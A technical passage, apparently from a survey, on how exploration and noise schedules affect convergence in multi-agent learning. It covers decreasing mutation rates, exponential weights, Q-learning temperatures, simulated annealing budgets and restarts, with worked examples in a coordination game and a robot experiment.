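### Sufficient conditions and sharp ones

The block argument uses a stronger condition than convergence requires. It keeps every state reachable from every other, but it is enough for two copies of the process to be able to reach one common state at the same time. Pak (2008), in *Stochastic stability and time-dependent mutations*, gives a weaker condition of this kind for evolutionary models, where a player's random mistake is usually called a mutation. If the mutation rate goes to zero slowly enough and its total variation is finite, the process has a limiting distribution, whatever the details of the mutation process.

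Pak's bound on how fast exploration may decrease depends on the minimum coradius. The coradius of a recurrent class is the resistance of the easiest path to it from the worst starting state. If the minimum is R, the process can reach the class with that coradius from any state with probability of order at least ε^R. An infinite sum of ε^R over all periods is therefore enough to make the effect of the starting state disappear in the long run.

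Even this can be too cautious, because play can rest at intermediate profiles and continue later. Hajek's depth condition for simulated annealing accounts for this and is sharp, meaning the process fails to converge if the temperature falls any faster than the condition allows.

The choice of condition matters, as the A/B game with halved payoffs and two added useless actions shows. PIPIP's own schedule is t^(−1/4). In the coradius calculation, two players who are both using other actions can reach (A, A) by trying A together, so the resistance is 2. Moving from (B, B) to a mismatched profile has a resistance of only 1.3, and the players can then stay at that profile until the next experiment.

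| What must remain possible | Schedule | Round in which the rate reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching any state from any other in one block | t^(−1/4) | 100 million |
| Reaching (A, A) from any profile | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Leaving (B, B) for a mismatched profile | t^(−1/1.3) | 400 |

The slowest schedule is the easiest to justify because a designer can calculate it without knowing the payoffs. The other two require knowing the game's equilibria and the paths between them.

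Robles (1998), in *Evolution with Changing Mutation Rates*, finds that if behaviour is ergodic under mutation rates that decline to zero, the long-run equilibrium is the same as under small constant rates. But the conditions for ergodicity become more restrictive as the population grows.

In the 100-player version of the A/B game, 38 simultaneous mistakes move everyone from B to A. For the sum of ε^38 over all rounds to be infinite, the exploration rate ε can fall no faster than about t^(−1/38). At that pace, the rate is still 0.70 after a million rounds and takes about 270 billion rounds to reach one half. With 1,000 players, the move takes 376 mistakes, and the corresponding rate reaches one half after about 10¹¹³ rounds.

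### What converges, and in what sense

Three guarantees are easy to confuse. With a small fixed exploration rate, the probability that players are at a target profile in a late round is above a chosen p. When play converges in probability, this probability goes to one. When play converges almost surely, or "with probability one", the players eventually stay at the target forever.

We can tell the last two apart by adding up the probabilities of leaving the target in each round. If experiments are independent and this sum is infinite, the players leave infinitely often, so play cannot converge almost surely.

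The stored baselines can still do so, as they do under safe experimentation. In the A/B game with ε_t = t^(−1/2), even if the pair had started at (A, A), experiments would have interrupted play in about 2,000 of the first million rounds, or 0.2 percent. That share goes to zero over time, although the number of interruptions grows without bound.

For many applications, convergence in probability is enough, because it implies that the expected share of rounds at the target goes to one. A stronger form of convergence matters if a single departure from the target could be harmful, for example when a robot's experiment could cause a collision.

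Several papers, including those by Hu and colleagues and by Ali and colleagues, claim convergence with probability one but prove only convergence in probability. The conditions set by Hu and colleagues rule out convergence with probability one. The product of the players' experimentation rates has an infinite sum, and each player's rate is at least as large as that product, so every player experiments infinitely often. Hu and colleagues also attribute convergence with probability one to Zhu and Martinez, who claim only convergence in probability.

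### Common gaps

Proofs often assume that all players share one rate. Hu and colleagues allow different rates, but only if each is a fixed multiple of a common rate plus a deviation that vanishes fast enough. Fixed multiples leave the resistances unchanged, but rates that decay as different powers of t can change them. Suppose the first player in the A/B game follows Young's trial-and-error rule at rate ε and the second at rate ε³. The most likely way out of either equilibrium is now for the first player to experiment twice in a row, which has probability ε². The long-run share of time the pair spends at (A, A) falls from about 70 percent to 50 percent. Checking that the product of the rates has an infinite sum would not reveal this change.

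Rates that depend on the state can also change the resistances, which is how Bergin and Lipman could make almost any outcome stable. Van Damme and Weibull replied with a model in which avoiding mistakes takes effort, but their reply does not resolve the problem. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that their result comes from assuming that players consider payoff losses when choosing their rates, rather than from the effort. A proof for a state-dependent rule should therefore start again from step 3, using the rates the players will actually follow.

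Noisy payoffs complicate step 4 because, even with ε = 0, a lucky payoff can make a player adopt a worse action, so an equilibrium may no longer be a recurrent class. In their proof for sample experimentation, Marden and colleagues avoid this by tracking the baselines from one exploration phase to the next. Their unperturbed process is one in which players always identify their better replies correctly. The perturbation is then the chance that a player misjudges an action, which the designer can make as small as desired by lengthening the phases.

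This proof covers fixed rates. If the designer lowers ε but keeps the phase length constant, players try their other actions less and less often, so their comparisons between actions become less reliable. A proof for a falling rate therefore has to let the phases grow longer, and it must show that errors become rare quickly enough that they don't determine the outcome.

Strong ergodicity does not establish how long convergence takes. A common objection to stochastic stability is that, under constant noise, the expected wait for the selected equilibrium grows exponentially as the noise goes to zero. *Waiting times in evolutionary dynamics with time-decreasing noise* addresses this objection by using results on simulated annealing to show that expected waits need not go to infinity when the noise decreases over time.

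Under safe experimentation in the A/B game, the average wait at (B, B) is infinite with ε_t = t^(−1/2) and only about 10 rounds with ε_t = t^(−1/4). But the second schedule decreases more slowly, so the players keep experimenting at a high rate for much longer after they escape. A designer who needs a result by a particular round has to calculate both the chance that the players have escaped by then and the loss from continued experiments.

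## Exploration in rules that learn value estimates or mixed strategies

In most of the rules so far, players remember only a few recent actions and payoffs. Other algorithms keep a running estimate of each action's value, or a mixed strategy, and adjust it a little after every round. A player who rarely tries an action has a poor estimate of its value, so the accuracy of the estimates depends on exploration. The designer must also choose a step size, which sets how far one round's payoff can move the estimates, and match its schedule to the exploration schedule.

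### Exponential weights with payoff-only feedback

*Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games* (Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos, 2017) studies a rule called exponential weights. Each player keeps a score Y(a) for each of its k actions. In round n, each player follows four steps.

1. It converts the scores into log-linear probabilities, Λ(a) = exp(Y(a)) / Σ exp(Y(b)).
2. It plays action a with probability X(a) = ε/k + (1 − ε)Λ(a).
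3. It receives a payoff u. It estimates the value of the action it played as u/X(a) and the value of every other action as 0.
4. It multiplies each estimate by the step size γ_n and adds the result to that action's score.

The exploration factor ε is the probability of a uniformly random draw. Because the scores accumulate, the log-linear probabilities become more extreme even though the temperature is constant.

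Dividing by X(a) makes the estimates correct on average, because it gives more weight to actions that the player rarely tries, but it also makes them very noisy. In the A/B game, if the partner always plays A, a player who picks A half the time estimates A's value as 2 or 0 with equal probability. If the player picks A in only 1 percent of rounds, the estimate is 100 in those rounds and 0 in the rest. The average is 1 in both cases, but the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 10. In general, the variance grows as 1/X(a), so without exploration it has no upper limit. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, X(a) is at least 0.05, so no estimate in this game can exceed 20.

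Cohen and colleagues prove a result for constant ε in generic potential games, where small changes in payoffs neither create nor destroy equilibria. If γ_n is proportional to n^(−b), with b above 0 and at most 1, the mixed strategies converge with probability one to an approximate equilibrium. The most that a player could gain by deviating from it goes to zero with ε. When the limit is a pure equilibrium blurred only by the random draws, the probability of each equilibrium action is eventually at least

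1 − ε − B exp(−C(γ₁ + … + γ_n)),

for some positive constants B and C. The players learn quickly, but they keep paying for exploration, as under simple experimentation.

Players need exploration only to estimate the payoffs of actions they did not play. Cohen and colleagues prove that if players receive these estimates directly, play converges to an exact equilibrium without exploration (ε = 0), as long as the noise is not too extreme.

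With payoff-only feedback, players can still reach an exact equilibrium if ε_n falls to zero. The step exponent b must now be above 1/2, and the two sequences must meet three conditions:

- γ_n/ε_n² goes to zero.
- The sum of γ_n²/ε_n over all rounds is finite.
- (ε_n − ε_{n+1})/γ_n goes to zero.

The first condition ensures, among other things, that a single lucky payoff eventually has almost no effect, because the largest possible change in a score is of order γ_n/ε_n, which must then go to zero. The second condition keeps the total variance of the noise finite, and the third makes exploration change slowly compared with the scores.

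The conference proceedings print the third condition with γ_n² in place of γ_n, but that version contradicts the second condition. Because ε_n is the sum of all its later decreases, the printed version would make it much smaller than the sum of γ² over the remaining rounds, whereas the second condition makes it much larger. The paper's conference poster gives the version above.

For power schedules γ_n = n^(−b) and ε_n = n^(−a), the conditions require a to be less than both b/2 and 2b − 1. At b = 2/3, both limits are 1/3. The poster's 10,000 simulated runs of 1,000 rounds each use γ_n = 0.05 n^(−2/3) and ε_n = 0.1 n^(−1/4), which meet the conditions.

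Learning would be slow with these constants in the A/B game, because the step sizes add up to only about 1.4 over 1,000 rounds. If a player starts with equal scores and their partner always plays A, the log-linear odds of A would rise only to about four to one in that time. After a million rounds, the odds would be about three million to one, and almost all remaining departures from A would come from exploration, at a rate of 0.16 percent.

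Only the mixed strategies converge with probability one. The players keep drawing random actions forever, as under safe experimentation.

Slow exploration also does not help the players find a better equilibrium. Suppose both players in the A/B game almost always play B, with ε = 0.1. Each plays A at least 5 percent of the time, but against such a partner A earns only about 0.05, compared with 0.57 for B, so the scores keep moving towards B. A joint trial of A earns 1, but because the learning steps are small, this payoff is averaged with many lower ones and has little effect. Exploration would make A the better action only if it led each player to choose A more than 37.5 percent of the time, which requires ε above 0.75. Under safe experimentation, however, a single joint trial permanently changes the baselines.

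### Regret

Exponential weights became popular because it keeps regret low. A player's regret after T rounds is the total payoff its best single action would have earned against the others' actual play, minus the total payoff it received. Under the standard guarantee, regret grows no faster than √T whatever the other players do, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

Players can have low regret without converging to equilibrium. Suppose the players in the earlier game, where one wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, cycle through the four combinations of heads and tails in a fixed order. After every full cycle, each player has won half the rounds and would have done no better by always choosing the same side. Both therefore have zero regret, but none of the combinations they play is an equilibrium.

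If all players have low regret, the overall frequencies of the profiles they play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions over profiles from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. This requirement is weak enough that such a distribution can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. Cohen and colleagues cite a four-action variant of rock-paper-scissors where this happens.

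The two aims can also call for different schedules. With the poster's ε_n, a player in the A/B game makes about 4,200 random draws in the first million rounds, and about half pick the wrong action. The resulting loss grows as T^(3/4), faster than √T. The average loss per round still goes to zero, but a designer who cares only about regret would want less exploration.

### The speed limit in zero-sum games

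In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players have low regret, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, but their current strategies may keep cycling. Researchers call convergence of the current strategies last-iterate convergence. They often measure it by the exploitability gap, the total the two players could gain if each switched to a best reply to the other's current strategy.

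Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove that when players see only their own payoffs, their current strategies (the last iterate) converge more slowly than their average strategies. After T rounds, the gap of the average strategies can shrink as T^(−1/2), but no rule can guarantee that the root-mean-square gap of the current strategies shrinks faster than T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes about 10,000 rounds for the average strategies and at least 100 million for the current ones.

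The proof uses two versions of a two-by-two game with random losses. In both versions, the column player's equilibrium strategy is to play each column half the time. The row player's equilibrium strategy depends on an unknown number h, which is positive in one version and negative in the other. The row player should choose the first row 59 percent of the time at h = 0.05 and 43 percent of the time at h = −0.05.

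If the column player chooses the first column with probability 1/2 + d, the expected loss from the first row is

1/2 + d/3 − 2dh.

At d = 0, h has no effect on the row player's losses, so the row player cannot tell which version it is playing. Otherwise, it needs of the order of 1/(dh)² rounds to find out. A column player who always kept d at 1/2 would let it detect an h of order T^(−1/2). But last-iterate convergence forces d to shrink. If both d and the row player's error have to fall as t^(−a), the information available after T rounds is of order

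T^(1 − 2a) × h² = T^(1 − 4a),

with h = T^(−a). This is enough only if a is at most 1/4. As the column player approaches equilibrium, it therefore removes the information that the row player needs.

Fiegel and colleagues reach this limit, up to logarithmic factors, with a rule that separates exploration from exploitation. In round t, both players explore with probability p_t by running an ordinary low-regret algorithm and updating it. Otherwise, both play the equilibrium strategies that the algorithm currently recommends. The probabilities p_t must go to zero but have an infinite sum.

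If the players explore in round t with probability p_t = t^(−1/2), they have explored in about 2√t rounds by round t, so the error of their recommended strategies is of order t^(−1/4). Exploring in the current round adds an error of the same order to the root-mean-square gap. For the expected gap, p_t = t^(−1/3) is better and makes both errors of order t^(−1/3). The players do not communicate during play, but they must share one random number beforehand so that they explore in the same rounds.

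*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) improved the best high-probability guarantee for last-iterate convergence from T^(−1/8) to T^(−1/5). *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives the optimal rates with payoff-only feedback as t^(−1/3) in expectation and t^(−1/4) with high probability. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) extends the T^(−1/4) rate to games in which players choose points from convex sets.

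Seeing the opponent's actions can remove the limit. Fiegel and colleagues argue that players could then estimate the whole payoff table with an error of order t^(−1/2), provided they play every action often enough. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* explains why turning this idea into a proof is hard. But *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) reports that another 2026 paper obtained a high-probability rate of t^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the size of the game.

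The limit comes from equilibria where players must mix between equally good actions. At a strict pure equilibrium such as (A, A), the other action stays clearly worse, so each trial remains informative.

### Smooth Q-learning at a fixed temperature

In smooth Q-learning, each player keeps a value Q(a) for each action and moves it a fraction α of the way towards that action's latest payoff r(a):

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r(a) − Q(a)].

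The player then chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ). Old payoffs gradually lose their influence, so the values stay on the scale of the payoffs. Unlike under exponential weights, the temperature τ therefore permanently limits how strongly the player can favor one action.

The convergence theorems below are for a continuous-time version in which r(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the other players' current mixed strategies. Players know this payoff for every action, so the theorems do not cover the sampling noise that makes learning from payoffs alone difficult.

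If the values stop changing, each Q(a) equals the expected payoff r(a), and every player chooses actions with log-linear probabilities based on these payoffs. Economists call this a quantal-response equilibrium. If every action starts with a positive probability, smooth Q-learning at a fixed positive temperature can settle only at a quantal-response equilibrium. When the temperature is high, such an equilibrium can be far from any Nash equilibrium.

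In the A/B game with equal temperatures, the probability x of playing A must satisfy

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.6x − 0.6)/τ)).

This equation has the following stable solutions.

| Temperature τ | x near (B, B) | x near (A, A) | Average payoff near (A, A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| 0.2 | 0.099 | 0.993 | 0.99 |
| 0.21 | none | 0.991 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 1 | none | 0.58 | 0.44 |

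At τ = 0.2 (equivalently, β = 5), a pair that starts near (B, B) stays there forever, although each player picks A about 10 percent of the time. Under log-linear learning at the same temperature, the pair reaches (A, A) after 43 rounds on average. Log-linear learners can leave (B, B) because they respond to each other's latest action, so one mistake can lead to another, whereas these Q-learners respond only to average behaviour.

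### Raising exploration and lowering it again

The solution near (B, B) disappears once τ exceeds about 0.208. If a pair near (B, B) raises its temperature above this value for long enough, both players move towards A and stay there when the temperature falls again. A pair that kept τ at 0.1 throughout would still be playing B, so a temporary increase in exploration can have a permanent effect.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, show that this can also make players worse off. They prove that smooth Q-learning in potential games converges to the set of quantal-response equilibria at any fixed positive temperature, then study the effect of changing players' temperatures. In one example, a Stag Hunt, two players each receive 3 if both choose the first action and 1.5 if both choose the second. If their choices differ, the player who chose the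 first action receives 0 and the other receives 2.

Against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action, the first action earns 1.5 and the second earns 1.75, so the equilibrium with payoffs of 1.5 is risk-dominant. When both players have the same temperature τ, the solution near the better equilibrium disappears once τ exceeds about 0.36. Players who raise τ above this level and then stop exploring end up with half their original payoff. Only one of them needs to explore heavily, because the other then faces a nearly random partner and switches to the second action.

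Leonardos and Piliouras prove that, for any number M, exploration multiplies payoffs by at least M in some potential games and divides them by at least M in others. In a Stag Hunt with modified payoffs, for example, each player receives 100 if both choose the first action and 1 if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the player on the first action receives 0 and the other receives 99.5. A player who deviates alone loses only 0.5 at the first equilibrium but 1 at the second. Raising τ above about 0.16 and lowering it again therefore takes the pair from 100 each to 1 each.

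As in log-linear learning, the potential determines the result in these examples, and a profile with high potential need not have high payoffs. A designer should check which equilibrium is risk-dominant before using a burst of exploration.

If the players prefer different equilibria, the outcome can depend on when each one explores. Leonardos and Piliouras simulate a game in which the first player earns 1.5 and the second earns 1 at one equilibrium, while at the other they earn 1 and 2. In both cases they compare, the first player raises and then lowers its exploration. When the second player does the same, the pair ends at a different equilibrium than when the second player starts high and only lowers its exploration.

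In a larger simulation, two players had ten actions each and a random potential. The 100 runs started from different points and initially settled at different local optima. After one cycle of high exploration, they all ended at the profile with the highest potential. This result comes from one random game, and the theory does not guarantee it in general.

### How much exploration makes play stable

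Outside potential games, smooth Q-learning may cycle or behave chaotically. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, prove that enough exploration prevents this in any finite game. With N players, play converges to a unique quantal-response equilibrium if every player's temperature satisfies

τ > δ(N − 1).

The influence bound δ is the most that one player can change the payoff of another player's action by switching actions. At a high enough temperature, each player's tendency to randomise outweighs its reactions to the others.

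The condition is sufficient but can be much stronger than necessary. In the A/B game, δ = 1, so the theorem requires τ above 1, although the equilibrium is already unique at τ = 0.21. At τ = 1, the pair earns only 0.44 on average. Hussain and colleagues also show that play that never settles can yield higher payoffs than the equilibrium, so stability does not always justify the lost payoff.

The temperature threshold becomes very high in large groups. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower threshold for players who interact only with their neighbours in a network. Each player i needs a temperature above its influence bound δᵢ times its number of neighbours. In a ring, every player has two neighbours, so the threshold does not grow with the number of players.

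A second condition replaces δᵢ with half of a measure of how closely neighbours' interests coincide, and uses the largest number of neighbours that any player has. For Shapley's three-action game with 15 players, this condition requires a temperature above 2 in a ring and above 14 if all players interact with each other. When every pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game, the measure is zero and any positive temperature is enough. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, prove this for a wider class of games, in which only a weighted sum of all the players' payoffs has to be zero.

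These thresholds can serve as the starting point of a schedule. Hussain and colleagues show that the most player i can gain by deviating from a quantal-response equilibrium is exactly

τᵢ × [ln xᵢ,max + H(xᵢ)],

where xᵢ,max is the probability of its most likely action and H(xᵢ) is the entropy of its mixed strategy, −Σ x ln x. In the A/B game, this gain is about 0.14 at τ = 1 and 0.009 at τ = 0.21. Their scheme uses the formula to decide whose exploration to reduce.

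1. Start with temperatures above the thresholds and let the players learn.
2. Find the player with the most to gain by deviating, and lower its temperature.
3. Let play settle again. As a test, check whether each action's probability stays almost constant over a window of recent rounds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the test fails, then use the last equilibrium that passed.

In a simulation with five players, the possible gains from deviating fell until the test failed after about 80,000 iterations. These gains also fell across 500 random games with 15 players in a ring. The scheme needs every player's mixed strategy, so a central coordinator has to run it.

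The test checks whether play is stable but doesn't measure how good the equilibrium is. In the A/B game, the scheme would follow the solution near (A, A) as the temperature falls. In the Stag Hunt, it would lead to the equilibrium with a payoff of 1.5. Both are potential games, so learning may stay stable at every temperature, and the designer would have to decide separately when to stop.

### Games whose state changes

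In a stochastic game, the players' actions affect their immediate payoffs and the state in the next round. A policy specifies an action for each state. Players have to learn the long-run value of each action, which changes whenever another player changes its policy.

In *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, Arslan and Yüksel (2015) use exploration phases like those of sample experimentation, with a constant experimentation rate ρ and inertia. A player needs to see only the state and its own actions and costs, and need not know that other players exist.

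The player updates a value estimate for the state and action that just occurred, instead of averaging payoffs. The step size is n^(−r), where 1/2 < r ≤ 1 and n is the number of times that pair has occurred in the current phase. At the end of the phase, if the player's baseline policy is not close to the best according to its estimates, the player may switch to a randomly chosen policy that is. The player then resets the estimates and the step sizes.

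Since the other players' baseline policies and experimentation rates are fixed during a phase, the player faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The step size has to start high again in the next phase because the old estimates may be based on policies that the others no longer use.

The theorem covers games weakly acyclic under best replies, if the players can reach every state from every other and both ρ and the tolerance for near-best policies are small enough. If the phase lengths grow without limit, the probability that the baseline policies form an equilibrium goes to one. If the phase lengths grow fast enough, the policies settle at an equilibrium with probability one. A second version of the algorithm also handles games weakly acyclic only under better replies.

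Arslan and Yüksel do not calculate the phase lengths, which can be large because experiments are spread over all the states. For example, with ten equally common states, two actions and ρ = 0.02, a phase of 10,000 rounds contains only about ten trials of the non-baseline action in each state.

Logit-Q dynamics avoid coordinated phases. *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Donmez, Unlu and Sayin, 2023) combines log-linear learning at a fixed temperature with Q-learning, for teams in which all players receive the same payoff. In each round, a player allowed to revise its action treats its value estimates for the current state as payoffs and assumes that the others will repeat their latest actions in that state. The players then update their estimates with a step size that goes to zero.

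The shrinking step size replaces the phases. Once the estimates change slowly enough, the players have time to approach the long-run behaviour of log-linear learning before the estimated payoffs change much. The proof divides time into ever longer epochs, but the players do not need to know when these begin. Donmez and colleagues prove that the estimated play comes close to an equilibrium with the highest team payoff, and they bound the error. By contrast, Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm may settle at any equilibrium, including one as poor as (B, B).

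The stronger result requires more information. Logit-Q players must see everyone's actions and keep a value for every action profile in each state. With five players and three actions each, every player keeps 243 values per state, compared with 3 for each of Arslan and Yüksel's players. A low temperature also slows learning. At τ = 0.05, a pair in the A/B game takes about 325,000 rounds to get from (B, B) to (A, A) even when the payoffs are known and fixed, so the estimates would have to stay nearly constant for at least that long.

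## Running a schedule on a limited budget or in a changing game

Convergence theorems describe what happens in an unchanging game as the number of rounds goes to infinity, but a designer has only T rounds, and the game may change during them.

### Ten thousand rounds in the A/B game

Suppose a pair using log-linear learning starts at (B, B) and has T = 10,000 rounds. With a fixed β, the chance that it is not at (A, A) at the end is approximately

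exp(−0.4β) + exp(−T / (2 exp(0.6β))).

The first term is roughly the long-run probability of (B, B), which falls as β rises. The second term, which rises with β, is the chance that the pair has not yet escaped, given an average wait of about 2 exp(0.6β) rounds. At β = 11 the terms are 0.012 and 0.001. Their sum, 1.3 percent, is about the lowest possible with any fixed β.

The exact values need only one recursion, which also works when β changes. Let v be the expected share of players on B, p the chance that a revising player picks A against B, and s the chance that it picks B against A. The partner of the revising player is on B with probability v, and it keeps its action. After the round, the expected share on B is therefore

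½v + ½[v(1 − p) + (1 − v)s],

and the probability of (A, A) is (1 − v)(1 − s). The table gives the chance of not being at (A, A) after three different numbers of rounds.

| Setting | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| β = 10 | 30% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| β = 11 | 51% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| β = 20 | 99.7% | 97% | 4.7% |
| Best fixed β for that budget | 5.0% (β = 7.7) | 1.3% (β = 11) | 0.08% (β = 18) |
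| Cooling, τ = 0.6/ln t | 7.2% | 2.6% | 0.29% |
| Cooling, τ = 0.8/ln t | 3.8% | 1.1% | 0.10% |

With 10,000 rounds, any fixed β between about 9.1 and 11.8 does better than cooling at 0.6/ln t, where 0.6 is the smallest constant that Hajek's theorem allows. Cooling at 0.8/ln t does slightly better than the best fixed β. When the budget is known, a well-chosen fixed β is therefore about as good as cooling. Cooling is more useful across different budgets, because the same schedule performs close to the best fixed β at 1,000, 10,000 and a million rounds, whereas β = 11 is a poor choice for 1,000 rounds and β = 7.7 is a poor choice for a million.

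Both approaches require some idea of how deep the trap is, and both are safer with too much noise than too little. After 10,000 rounds, the chance of failure is 2.7 percent at β = 9 and 13 percent at β = 13. With the best fixed β in this game, the average wait is between a tenth and a fifth of the budget.

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis explain in *Simulated Annealing*, a chapter of *Probability and Algorithms*, that cooling at d/ln t behaves much like a series of runs at β = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the run at β = k lasting exp(kd) rounds. With d = 0.8, the run at β = 10 lasts about 3,000 rounds, nearly four times the 800 or so that the pair needs to approach its stationary distribution. With d = 0.6, it lasts only about 400 rounds, so the pair never catches up with that distribution.

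### When no single temperature works

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis wrote in 1992 that no convincing theoretical argument favoured cooling over a constant temperature. Researchers have since found problems where cooling is much better. *Simulated Annealing is a Polynomial-Time Approximation Scheme for the Minimum Spanning Tree* (Doerr, Rajabi and Witt, 2022) reviews several of them. On one, called VALLEY, the search takes exponential time at any fixed temperature, but time of order n⁵ log n with a suitable cooling schedule, where n is the problem size. Wegener (2005) found a similar gap for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects a network. But a constant temperature is enough for some other problems, including certain random instances of graph bisection.

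A fixed temperature can fail when payoffs differ greatly in size. Suppose one pair plays the A/B game and another plays it with every payoff multiplied by ten. In each round, one player from each pair revises, and all four players use the same β. Both pairs start at (B, B) and play for 20,000 rounds.

The second pair responds to β as the first would to 10β. At β = 11, the second pair would take about exp(66) rounds to leave (B, B). At β = 1.1 it can leave, but the first pair then plays almost at random and is at (A, A) only 43 percent of the time. No fixed β gives more than about a 46 percent chance that both pairs are at (A, A) in the last round. Using β = 1.1 for the first 10,000 rounds and β = 11 for the rest raises that chance to about 97 percent. The lower β lets the second pair, which has the larger payoffs, reach (A, A), and the higher β then brings the first pair there while keeping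 the second in place.

### Floors, faster decay and restarts

A common compromise is to lower the noise to a floor and keep it there. In the A/B game, the designer could cool at 0.8/ln t until β reaches 11, at about round 6,600, and then hold it there. After 10,000 rounds, the chance that the pair is not at (A, A) is 1.2 percent, and it stays at that level. With a floor, play no longer converges to the best profile, but the guarantee for fixed noise still holds, so long-run play is as good as the floor allows. The remaining noise also lets the pair leave a profile that has become worse.

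*Mixing time and simulated annealing for the stochastic cellular automata* (2020) notes that engineers often use exponential schedules, which cool faster than the theorem permits. If β in the A/B game grows by a constant factor each round, from 1 to 20 over 10,000 rounds, the final chance of failure is about 2 percent, slightly lower than with the schedule 0.6/ln t. But further escapes are then so rare that the chance would still be about 2 percent after a million rounds. The theorem's convergence guarantee doesn't apply to this schedule, and neither does the fixed-noise guarantee if the temperature goes to zero.

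The best schedule also depends on the budget when the aim is to sample from a distribution rather than to optimise. *Temperature and Friction Accelerated Sampling of Boltzmann-Gibbs Distribution* (2010) finds that with too few steps, a constant temperature works better than any cooling schedule.

A designer who suspects that the players have frozen can restart the run with slower cooling. Doerr and colleagues suggest doing this for minimum spanning trees until the result is good enough. They stop each run once the temperature is somewhat below the smallest link weight, because the algorithm will then almost certainly add no new links. In a game, the equivalent of the smallest link weight is the smallest payoff loss that a player must accept to leave a trap.

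Restarts work best if the players remember the best profile found so far. In the A/B game, a pair that plays at β = 5 for 300 rounds has a 0.08 percent chance of never playing (A, A). If both players then switch off the noise and return to the action that gave them their highest payoff, they stay at (A, A) permanently. This beats every setting in the table for 10,000 rounds. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis make the same point about asymptotic guarantees. At any fixed temperature, even an infinite one, the chance of never having visited an optimum falls exponentially with time, while their bound for cooling falls only as a power of time. They warn that the constants are so large that neither bound is very informative about realistic runs.

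Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, analyse this strategy for continuous problems. They run N independent searches at a fixed temperature, keep the best point that any of them finds, and then improve it with the noise switched off. Let δ be the acceptable chance of failure, E the height of the main barrier, and η how far a point can be from the optimal cost and still lead to the optimum without noise. The search takes time of order

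N × exp(E × ln(1/δ) / (ηN)),

plus a final stage whose length grows only as the logarithm of the required accuracy. With E = 1, η = 0.5 and δ = 1 percent, the formula gives 10,000 units of time for one search and 200 for two. For simulated annealing, η gives way to the required accuracy and N is 1, so an accuracy of 0.05 gives 10⁴⁰. These are low-temperature approximations that ignore constant factors, and Kontoyiannis and Meyn find that they can be unreliable in high dimensions. The contrast is also weaker in a finite game, where an accuracy finer than the gap between the best and second-best potential costs nothing extra.

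To remember the best action profile, the players need a common measure of success. If each player earns its highest payoff at a different equilibrium and returns to the action it played there, their actions will not match. The players also need to stop experimenting in the same round.

Restarts without noise fail when many parts of the game must all reach the right outcome. If fifty separate A/B pairs start at random and follow only better replies, the probability that they all reach (A, A) is 2⁻⁵⁰, so one success takes about 10¹⁵ restarts on average. With noise, each pair can correct its own mistake while the others stay where they are. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe an example by Hajek with N identical, unconnected problems, in which a suitable constant temperature finds the optimum in a time that grows only as a power of N.

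Reheating raises the temperature without discarding the current profile. According to *A New Approach to the Optimal Target Selection Problem*, ordinary simulated annealing typically needs such a reset when a search is trapped and the temperature is too low to free it. The paper's hybrid method reheats automatically when necessary. Reheating can be better than any schedule that only cools. Hajek and Sasaki (1989), in *Simulated annealing—to cool or not*, found a class of problems for which no steadily falling temperature sequence is optimal by certain natural criteria. Hajek's guarantee applies from the last reset if the designer reheats a limited number of times and then cools slowly enough, but play cannot converge if reheating never stops.

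When a schedule changes temperature only once, the timing of the switch can also matter. In *Escaping Local Minima*, Ramachandran and Krishnamachari (2026) simulated a search that starts in the worse of two valleys, with the temperature first set at 10 and later lowered to 3. The best time to switch generally rose with the predicted time to leave the first valley. A designer could therefore estimate the escape time from trial runs, then try switching times of that order.

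### Robots behind obstacles

Goto and colleagues tested PIPIP, in which players sometimes keep a worse action, on four wheeled robots. The robots moved on a 2.7 by 1.8 metre field divided into 54 squares. In each round, each robot could stay where it was or move to any neighbouring square. Each robot could sense points within 0.3 metres, and its payoff was the total value of those points, with each point's value divided by the number of robots sensing it.

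The robots started in one corner and did not know which points were valuable. The value was highest near the opposite corner and fell off quickly around it. Four blocked squares formed a diagonal barrier in between, creating poor equilibria just in front of it. The test compared the rule with Zhu and Martinez's synchronous rule, in which a player always returns to the better of its last two actions. Both rules used a fixed experimentation rate of 0.15.

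After 700 rounds, all four robots using PIPIP had reached the valuable area, but three of the four using the synchronous rule were still behind the barrier. At an experimentation rate of 0.3, some robots using the synchronous rule still failed to reach the area, while one using PIPIP reached it but later left across the barrier. At that rate, all four robots refrain from experimenting in only 24 percent of rounds, compared with 52 percent at a rate of 0.15.

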